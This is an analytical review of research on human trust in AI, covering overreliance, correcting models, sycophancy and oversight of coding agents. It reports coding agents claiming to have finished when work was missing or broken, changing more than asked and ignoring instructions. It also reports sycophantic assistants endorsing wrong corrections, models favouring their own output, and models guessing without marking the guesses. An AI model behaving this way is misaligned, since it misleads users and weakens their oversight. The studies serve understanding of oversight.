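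These answers may overstate the misunderstanding. All participants, including those who gave the model no feedback, had told the researchers the right label for each message, and some may have assumed that the model would receive these labels. Others may have answered with the label they knew to be right instead of the one they expected the model to choose. Still, a user who expects a mail filter to improve over time could mistake steady performance for failure and begin to distrust the filter.

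### Why fixing errors might lower trust

Renner's first experiment seems to contradict the 2020 one, because feedback raised trust in the e-mail classifier and lowered trust in the face detector. The questions help explain the difference. Renner asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's messages, just after telling them that it was about to learn from their feedback, so they could reasonably answer with the improved model in mind. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably and whether its outputs were as good as a competent person's, which directs attention to the errors already made.

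The two experiments agree more closely on perceived accuracy. Renner's participants who suggested words rated the weak model as less accurate than did those who gave no feedback, although they were the group most inclined to expect improvement. Giving feedback can therefore lower a person's opinion of the current model while raising their expectations for the next one.

If fixing errors makes them memorable, it should lower estimates of accuracy whether or not the system improves, as it did in the 2020 study. Memory might also explain why editing keywords had no such effect. People did extra work on photographs only when the system had made an error, but they edited keywords even for texts it had classified correctly, so that work did not single out the errors. But Renner's participants suggested words for every message, whether the model was right or wrong about it, and still thought the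 weak model less accurate, which memory for errors doesn't readily explain. Participants in these experiments were not asked which outputs had been wrong. A researcher could test the idea by having one group redraw boxes that were already correct. This group should think as badly of the system as people who fix errors do if tedium is to blame, but better of it if memory is.

Another possible cause is the feeling of being ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a leader less if the leader asked for their input and then ignored it. If users react to models the same way, fixing errors should hurt trust mainly when the system fails to improve, which the 2020 experiment did not show, and mainly among people who believe it is learning, which the 2026 experiment did not show. Neither experiment was a strong test, though, because each round brought new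 photographs and participants could not check whether a particular correction had worked. People who reorder words in a topic model can check, yet users of the system that hardly ever made the change they asked for reported about as much trust as other users.

A sense of ownership should instead make people more tolerant of errors. Ownership fits the results of the experiments on adjusting forecasts, where most people chose the model before seeing any errors, so memory of errors could not have influenced their choice. Their indifference to the size of the adjustment suggests that they valued having a say more than the extra accuracy.

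Correcting boxes in photographs also gave Honeycutt's participants a say, but it did not make them more trusting. The most likely reason is that they had little to gain from it. Dietvorst's participants could leave a forecast alone, and any change they made counted towards their pay, whereas Honeycutt's had to correct every error in photographs they had no use for. Someone who moves an email out of the junk folder is more like Dietvorst's participants, because they get the email and perhaps a better filter. If emails from the same sender are still going to the junk folder a month later, correcting the filter may have become a chore like drawing boxes.

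## Overtrust and the loss of independent judgement

Users may start accepting a model's outputs without properly checking them once correcting it becomes a chore. They may also accept wrong outputs because an answer on the screen can seem more reliable than a vague memory, and because confident-sounding outputs can make users more confident too.

### The cost of a correction

Accepting an output usually takes one click or none, while correcting it takes some work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference affects how well people check an AI's work. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each of ten screens, the workers saw a table from a report and the AI's figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the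 errors and knew the right figures from earlier work by experts.

The experiment varied three things independently. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong, while the other half only had to flag it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

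People who had to enter the right value flagged fewer figures than people who only had to flag errors. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only flagged errors, and a regression that allowed for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy.

The paper's abstract stresses the extra errors that people accepted, although the results section calls this a "weak tendency". The arithmetic makes the requirement look even less harmful. Accuracy could rise by two points only if underreliance fell by more than overreliance rose, because with four wrong figures and three right ones, a point of overreliance lowers accuracy more than a point of underreliance does. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the requirement would have raised accuracy by nearly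 four points or more. An extra step can stop people from making careless corrections, even though it can also make them let errors through.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Surprisingly, three wrong figures in a row did not make people more suspicious, perhaps because they didn't notice the errors. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so there is little sign that the errors made them pause.

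Participants' attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. A week or more before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about these attitudes. Those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

The sceptics' advantage is partly due to the experiment's design, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches ten percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast does, but also rejects ten points more of the correct outputs. With four errors in seven outputs, the sceptic is slightly more accurate overall. With 20 errors in 100 outputs, the sceptic catches two more errors but rejects eight more correct outputs. The experiment is good evidence that attitudes affect how readily people accept an AI's work,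 but sceptics may not be the better reviewers of a model that is usually right.

A lack of effort also can't explain most of the errors people missed. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. Someone who doesn't understand a rule won't spot a violation by trying harder, which may be why the bonus didn't help. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so these results don't show how many mistakes people would have made without them.

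### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Beck's participants had to accept or reject each figure, but in many tasks a person can also decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some had access to an AI's answers. The researchers picked questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and from the second experiment onwards they used recordings of its wrong answers.

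In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 314 people | 36% | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1b, 310 people | 44% | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
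| 2, 812 people | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, 843 people, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, 853 people, with the AI's answer displayed automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The last experiment most resembles interactive machine learning, where the model's output is already on the screen when the user starts to think. In that experiment too, people hardly ever declined to answer, although they had not asked for advice.

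The AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, but it also led them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. Without stakes, participants got 27.5% of the questions right by themselves and 9.2% with the AI, or about 18 fewer per 100 questions. Yet their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

The scoring may explain a little of the drop in accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives. The correct answer was a Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". Someone guessing alone could score with a vague answer, but someone who copied the AI's specific answer, a Fiat 500, probably could not.

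With money at stake, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the third experiment, participants with stakes and access to the AI answered 92% of the questions, getting 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Participants without the AI answered 59%, getting 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents. The stakes made people more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with it rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this.

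Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a fluent answer set a lower threshold for how sure they must be before responding. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people became more confident because they trusted the AI. Suppose someone answers only when they are at least 50% sure. Alone, they are 30% sure of the turtle's colour, so they write "I don't know". After the AI names a colour, they are 76% sure, so they answer, even though their threshold is still 50%. If the threshold had fallen, more people would have answered while still unsure. The large rise in confidence fits the trust explanation at least as well, and the researchers list trust among the mechanisms they could not separate. The difference matters in practice because information about the AI's error rate should help people who trust it too much but may do little for people who no longer mind being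 unsure.

### What only wrong advice can reveal

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for the results. But the participants did not know how the researchers had picked the questions, and someone who expects an AI to know about films has reason to follow it until they see evidence against it. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the vehicle question but often got the others right. Confidence of 76 out of 100 was therefore much too high for these six answers, but it might have been reasonable for an AI's answers about films in general.

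The design also gave participants no correct advice, so it can't measure underreliance or show whether people could tell good advice from bad. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, most people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have benefited. The comparison group received no advice, so a wrong answer from a friend or a website might have had the same effect.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided the first of these problems by mixing right and wrong advice. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from deliberately handing part of a task to a tool such as a calculator. Their participants attempted seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that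 the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant.

| | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
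| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. People who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" the wrong advice would probably have been wrong anyway. Random assignment allows a better estimate. Having a wrong assistant available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but it could only affect the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it. Consulting it must therefore have lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). This means that wrong advice led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in roughly a quarter of consultations, which is still a large effect.

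"Surrender" may also be too strong a word. An answer that matches the assistant's doesn't show how much thought went into it, and some people may have read the assistant's explanation, checked it and still believed it.

People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Shaw and Nave emphasise that confidence rose even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. But people also solved more puzzles with the assistant, about 51% (the average of 71.0% and 31.5%) compared with 46% without it, so part of their extra confidence was justified. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points with the assistant and 20 without it, so most of the overconfidence was present even without AI.

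In a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 485 people, those limited to 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the assistant about as often as those with no limit (50% of puzzles against 54%), though the limit made them solve fewer puzzles. Shaw and Nave had expected people to rely on the assistant more when they were short of time.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among other participants, and followed slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%). They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than being warier of all advice, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

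Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped. Payment alone had modest effects in Marcoccia's experiments and negligible effects in Beck's. This suggests that the feedback accounted for much of the improvement, although the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion.

As in Beck's experiment, general attitudes predicted who accepted errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants whose reported trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice.

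### Confidence borrowed from the AI

An AI can also change people's confidence in answers they give without its help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people the income-guessing task that Ma and colleagues used. Participants did 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and each prediction was shown with a confidence score. These scores averaged 80.4%.

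Even in the second round, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. Any change in these ratings therefore had to come from earlier cases, not from the AI's answer on the same case.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gaps shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second round. In the third round, after the AI was gone, they were still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or made the decision while the person watched.

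Feedback weakened the effect. Half the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and in the third round their gaps were no longer significantly smaller than in the first. The change persisted among participants who received no feedback.

Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so the change in confidence left most of them worse calibrated. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving any closer to its confidence level would have made them more overconfident. Confidence also became less informative. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the third round this relationship had almost disappeared (0.03). People who choose between the AI's answer and their own by comparing their trust in the AI with their self-confidence then have little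 information to guide the choice.

The AI's stated confidence may not have caused all of this. Every participant worked with the AI in the second round, so there was no group to show how confidence changes with practice alone. Most people started below 80%, and they might have become more confident as they got used to the task. Li and colleagues point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so, which practice wouldn't explain. But unusually high ratings tend to fall when people repeat a task, even without an AI. A stronger test would give each group an AI that stated a different level of confidence, and check whether the groups' own confidence then differed.

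Li and colleagues found that people with borrowed confidence tended to rely on the AI too little. Among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those whose confidence was less well calibrated were misled by less of its wrong advice (a correlation of −0.23) but missed out on more of its right advice (0.34). Their final answers were also less accurate. They probably kept their own answers because they trusted them more than was warranted.

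Borrowed confidence looks more like overtrust once people have seen the AI's answer. Participants' average confidence was about 8 points away from the AI's in their first answers, but within about 3 points in their final decisions. Their confidence came closer to the AI's when they ended up agreeing with it than when they didn't. This does little harm if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, as it did here. If the AI had reported 95% confidence but been right 80% of the time, people would presumably have been too sure of the answers they took from it.

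Written advice can have a similar effect without stating a level of confidence. Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to plan an event with or without an AI's plan, and the plans raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each plan. People who chose to use the plans wrote more detailed answers, but tended not to check them thoroughly and left out key information. A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A topic model can fail in the same way if it has no topic for a subject that many of the documents discuss.

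Relying on a model can weaken users' independent ability as well as their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised with tutoring programs based on GPT-4. Students with the basic version did 48% better while using it, but 17% worse than a control group when they later worked without it. If the same happened to someone who relied on a model to sort documents, they would gradually become worse at recognising its mistakes.

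### When accepted errors become training data

An error that the user accepts in a single round of checking remains one error, but if the model then learns from the user's decisions, the error becomes a confirmed training example. In the earlier example, the hypothetical users A and B had a model that was right 80% of the time. A accepted 75% of its errors and rejected about 6% of its right outputs, while B accepted 20% and rejected 25%. The table shows what each would send back to the model after reviewing 1,000 items.

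| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors confirmed | 150 | 40 |
| Right outputs replaced with wrong labels | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong labels in total | 200 | 240 |
| Wrong labels found by rechecking every disagreement | 50 | 200 |
| Model's apparent accuracy, judged by the user's labels | 90% | 64% |

B sends back more wrong labels than A, but A's are harder to find. A colleague who rechecked only the labels that disagree with the model would find 200 of B's 240 mistakes but only 50 of A's 200, because A agreed with the model on the other 150.

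A's labels also make the model look better than it is. If someone tests the model against them, the 150 confirmed errors count as successes, and the model appears to be right 90% of the time. This could raise A's trust further, and A would then probably accept more errors in the next round.

A simple formula gives the share of wrong labels that a user sends back. If e is the model's error rate, r the user's overreliance rate and s the underreliance rate, then:

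share of wrong labels = r × e + s × (1 − e)

For A, this is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.20. A model that learned to reproduce these labels on similar items would still be wrong 20% of the time, and another round with A would not change that. If A accepted only half the errors and was otherwise the same, the error rate would fall to 15% after one round, then to about 13%, and would settle near 11%. This calculation is deliberately crude, because a real model can average out scattered mistakes and do better than its labels. It is less likely to average out a mistake that the user confirms every time.

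Repeated confirmation can also make an error harder to correct. In the example of the naive Bayes mail filter, "account" was ten times as frequent in the user's junk mail as in their good mail (40 against 4 per 10,000 words). Suppose the bank sends ten more letters, each 100 words long and containing "account" once, and the filter puts them all in the junk folder. If the user marks them all as "not junk", the ratio falls to about three to one. If the user overlooks them and the filter treats untouched messages as confirmed, the ratio rises to about eleven to one. The next correction has more evidence to overcome, even though the user never judged those ten letters to be junk.

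Beck's results show how often people confirm wrong labels, which is the first part of this process. Their participants let through 18% of the figures with mistyped digits, about 23% of those copied from the wrong place and 69% of those that broke the reporting rules. Each rate comes from very few tables, as only seven of the ten contained an error, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But they illustrate how checking can change the mix of errors as well as the number. If a model made 100 errors of each kind, about 110 of the 300 would survive, and 69 of those would be rule violations, whose share would rise from a third to almost two thirds. A model that learned from the checked labels would stop making digit errors sooner than it stopped breaking the reporting rules.

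Asking several people to check the same labels may not reveal overtrust. Beck and colleagues note that studies often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, but annotators who saw the same AI suggestion can agree because they all accepted the same mistake. They also cite earlier research in which people made more systematic errors when correcting a machine's labels than when labelling everything themselves.

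People can confirm a bias in this way too. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment where people chose between job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, their choices showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. Like Beck's experiment, this one measured what people accepted, not what a model would later learn from it. An employer that trained its next system on such choices would be training it largely on the first system's recommendations, although the records would list every choice as a person's decision.

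## Correcting chatbots and coding agents

Telling a chatbot that it has made a mistake usually changes only the conversation, whereas marking an email "not junk" changes the mail filter. The chatbot's language model produces each reply from the text so far, and its weights, the numerical settings fixed during training, stay the same during the conversation. A correction therefore affects later replies only while it remains in the text the model receives. A new conversation starts without it unless the program has saved it.

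Users can word such a correction however they like, but they can also lose it without noticing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands as well as writing code. Of these, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% reported losing progress when the agent's working text was unexpectedly reset. If an old mistake returns, the user may think the model has rejected the correction, when the correction is no longer in the working text.

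The original mistake also stays in the conversation, where the model may copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports tests of six small models that used software tools. Once the transcript contained a failed command and its error message, all six became more likely to write the same command again. They wrote that exact command in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy a command already in the transcript, and the error message made little difference. Larger models may be less prone to this, but a user whose corrections keep failing might do better to start a new conversation than to keep arguing in one full of failed attempts.

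### Replies that only look like corrections

The two measures from topic modelling, adherence and instability, also apply to conversations. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes three ways a correction sent as a message can fail. The model may repeat the mistake, which is low adherence. It may spoil something that was right, which is instability. Or it may fix the mistake but make new errors in the reasoning that follows.

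*Seq@K* (2026), which tests models by giving them feedback after each failed attempt, reports similar problems. On programming tasks, some models, especially those from DeepSeek and Qwen, resubmitted identical code. Users can easily spot that, but other failures look like progress. In one example, the model was supposed to refuse a man's request for a training plan and give his gender as the reason, but it gave the netball team he played for instead. After feedback, it reworded the refusal several times but kept the same reason. In other cases, the model followed the feedback but broke a requirement it had previously met. This happened mostly in tasks with many requirements and less often in programming.

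A successful revision doesn't show that the model used the correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers, such as swapped names, and varied how much the user's reply revealed. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 82% of the errors on average with no feedback, 85% when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 91% when the user pointed to the problem without giving the solution. On one of the four sets of answers, it fixed fewer errors when told only that the answer was wrong (80%) than with no feedback (85%). A user who writes "wrong" and gets a corrected answer may credit the message, although the model would usually have fixed the error anyway.

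It is harder for users to check whether a coding agent did what they asked. Among Wu's developers, 41% often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 51% said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they asked. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that when developers explicitly asked for logging, the lines of code that record what a program is doing, agents failed to comply 67% of the time. Only 1.3% of the code submissions contained such a request, so that figure may not hold for other instructions. Still, it shows why an agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence that it followed the instructions. Developers have to read the code to check for logging, which is harder than glancing at a topic's word list to see whether an added word is there. In Wu's study, 55% of developers found it hard to review large changes or changes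 spread over several files.

### When agreement carries no information

Chatbots often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a feedback loop in which an agreeable model reinforces users' existing beliefs and discourages them from examining those beliefs critically. When users correct a model, the relevant belief is often that their correction is right.

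How much a model's agreement should raise a user's confidence depends on how often the model also agrees with wrong corrections. The table applies Bayes' rule to three hypothetical models, assuming the user starts out 60% sure of a correction.

| | Accepts right corrections | Accepts wrong corrections | How sure the user should be if it accepts | How sure the user should be if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
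| Discerning model | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| Sycophantic model | 98% | 90% | 62% | 23% |
| Stubborn model | 20% | 10% | 75% | 57% |

Out of 100 such corrections, 60 are right and 40 wrong. The discerning model accepts 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so 82% of the 66 it accepts are right. The sycophantic model accepts nearly everything, so its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 60% to 62%. A user who mistakes it for the discerning model will be 82% sure instead. If they ask "are you sure?", get a second yes and treat it as independent evidence, their confidence will rise to 93%. The sycophantic model's rare refusals deserve more attention, because they should lower the user's confidence from 60% to 23%.

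In one condition, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) made an assistant even more sycophantic than this by instructing it never to say that the user was wrong and to back down whenever the user objected. An assistant that follows these instructions accepts right and wrong corrections equally often, so its agreement doesn't indicate whether a correction is right.

The table also shows a weakness in tests that measure only how often a model abandons a right answer when challenged. A model could get a perfect score by never changing its answers. A test also needs to challenge wrong answers and compare how often the model changes its answer in each case.

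Sycophancy changes what people think of themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outside judges had considered their side wrong, then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the judges. In the other, people recalled a similar conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by an estimated 2.1 points or so after reading a reply and about 1.0 after a conversation. The second effect may be smaller because people have firmer views about their own conflicts.

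Some participants in the second experiment may have been right, because the outside judges had assessed a similar case and not theirs. The comparison is still valid because participants were randomly assigned to an AI, but it is hard to say how many people the AI misled. Corrections usually concern facts or code, where a researcher can check who was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work by Rathje and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models raise people's confidence. The 2026 paper's own task, in which people try to discover a hidden rule, suits the question better than personal disputes do, because any extra confidence among people who never find the rule is clearly unwarranted.

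Sycophancy also removes the main benefit of a second opinion. In the earlier example of a user who is right 90% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time, at least one of them was right in 98 of 100 cases. If the model adopts the user's answer whenever they disagree, that number falls to 90. The user may come to trust the model more, since it seems to reach the same answers.

Models can also favour their own work over the user's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier summary, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), lists graphic design and planning research projects among the tasks.

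If a user rewrites a model's paragraph and asks which version is better, the model may therefore choose its own. If it nearly always does so, its choice should hardly affect the user's confidence. In the table, the stubborn model's refusal lowers confidence only from 60% to 57%. A user who already doubts their own ability is likely to give the model's choice more weight. The same model could be both sycophantic and stubborn, for example if it yields when a user objects but prefers its own text when comparing two drafts.

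### How often models guess

A user who questions a chatbot's answer needs to know roughly how likely it was to be right, and leading models differ greatly in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" considers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

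A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. If a is the share of all questions the model answers correctly and g is its guess rate, then:

share of given answers that are wrong = g(1 − a) / (a + g(1 − a))

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model with Carbon's knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate.

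| Per 100 questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Carbon's knowledge, Astra's guess rate | 58 | 25 | 17 | 30% |

Astra's real figure should be somewhat lower than 30%, because it answers more of these questions correctly than Carbon does. The questions are also hard, so all of these models should make fewer errors on everyday ones. But the models differ enough to affect how a user should respond to a surprising answer. If Argon contradicts a user's vague memory, the memory is probably wrong, but if the contradiction comes from a model that guesses freely, the user should look up the answer.

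Argon guesses less often, but it leaves half the questions unanswered. Someone with no other source might prefer a model that guesses, as long as they know which answers are guesses. Marcoccia's experiments showed that people rarely decline to answer once an AI has given them an answer, so if a model gives a wrong answer without marking it as a guess, little else is left to stop the error.

People seem to carry some of their trust from one task to another. If they did the same between models, a user who had learned that Argon's answers are almost always right would overtrust the model in the last row. Users may need to adjust their trust even when the same company releases a new version. Carbon is better than Argon overall, but the answers it gives are wrong nearly twice as often. Users may also need to trust a model more for some tasks than for others. GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its predecessor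 in Artificial Analysis' overall index but scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it more often left out key facts.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents can stop and ask permission before running a command, so users decide how far to trust them dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

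Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 62% had at some point skipped permission checks entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experience changes how people supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Users most often interrupted to supply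 missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

This may be right, but interruptions per turn are an uncertain measure of attention because turns vary in length. If a new user's turns contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain 20, then at interruption rates of 5% and 9% of turns, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222. The experienced user would not be supervising more closely. The two groups also contain different people, and those who lose patience with an agent may never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group could include more people who trusted it from the start.

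Outside researchers have found frequent corrections too. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users in real sessions interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Users also discard or rewrite much of what agents produce. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises an analysis of 6,000 sessions by Baumann and colleagues, who found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version that developers saved.

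However, users who object often may still miss the errors that matter. In *SWE-chat*, users who left all the coding to the agent objected about as often as those who wrote part of the code themselves. But their code gained 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote alone. People who leave everything to an agent may be less skilled or work on less important projects, so the difference isn't necessarily due to poorer checking. Still, since they objected about as often as the others, it is doubtful that they made up for writing no code by supervising more closely. They may have objected to problems like a misplaced button and missed security flaws.

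### Reliance without trust

Developers may approve an agent's actions without close review even when they worry that the actions are unsafe. In Wu's survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action this way, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. In the same survey, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 64% about agents having excessive permissions. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

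Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of its code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without reading it, against 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, did approve fewer of the riskier actions unread. They may be more cautious in general, or inspecting diffs may give them something concrete to look for.

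The survey depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, and its sample was not representative. But developers would be unlikely to exaggerate both their worries and their carelessness. A likelier explanation is that they rely on the agent more than they trust it because checking takes effort. Reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding for 59%, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep pace with agents.

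General attitudes seem to matter as well, as they did among the operators of the pasteurization plant. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2%. The remaining 70% includes any adjustments individual developers make for particular activities, so the 2% may understate how much they tailor autonomy to the activity. Still, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without reading them, and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate.

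### Telling earned trust from overtrust

An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, and neither is the higher rejection rate for plans. Developers may reject a safe and competent plan because they wanted something else, but they seldom have a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

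Planted errors provide better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers approved 800 commands that the check blocked and refused only six that it allowed.

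The company was promoting its own product, and the design probably exaggerates human carelessness. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People would presumably read more closely if their company's database were at stake. The announcement also doesn't give the share of safe commands that the automated check blocked in this experiment, so the comparison covers only the unsafe commands that were let through.

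Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain as earned trust. A session is too short to prove that an agent never does damage, although fifty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless and could justify reading less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue", which fits the result better than trust does.

Users can be right to intervene less over several months if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These averages don't show whether staff stopped checking the tasks where the agent had improved or checked less on all tasks.

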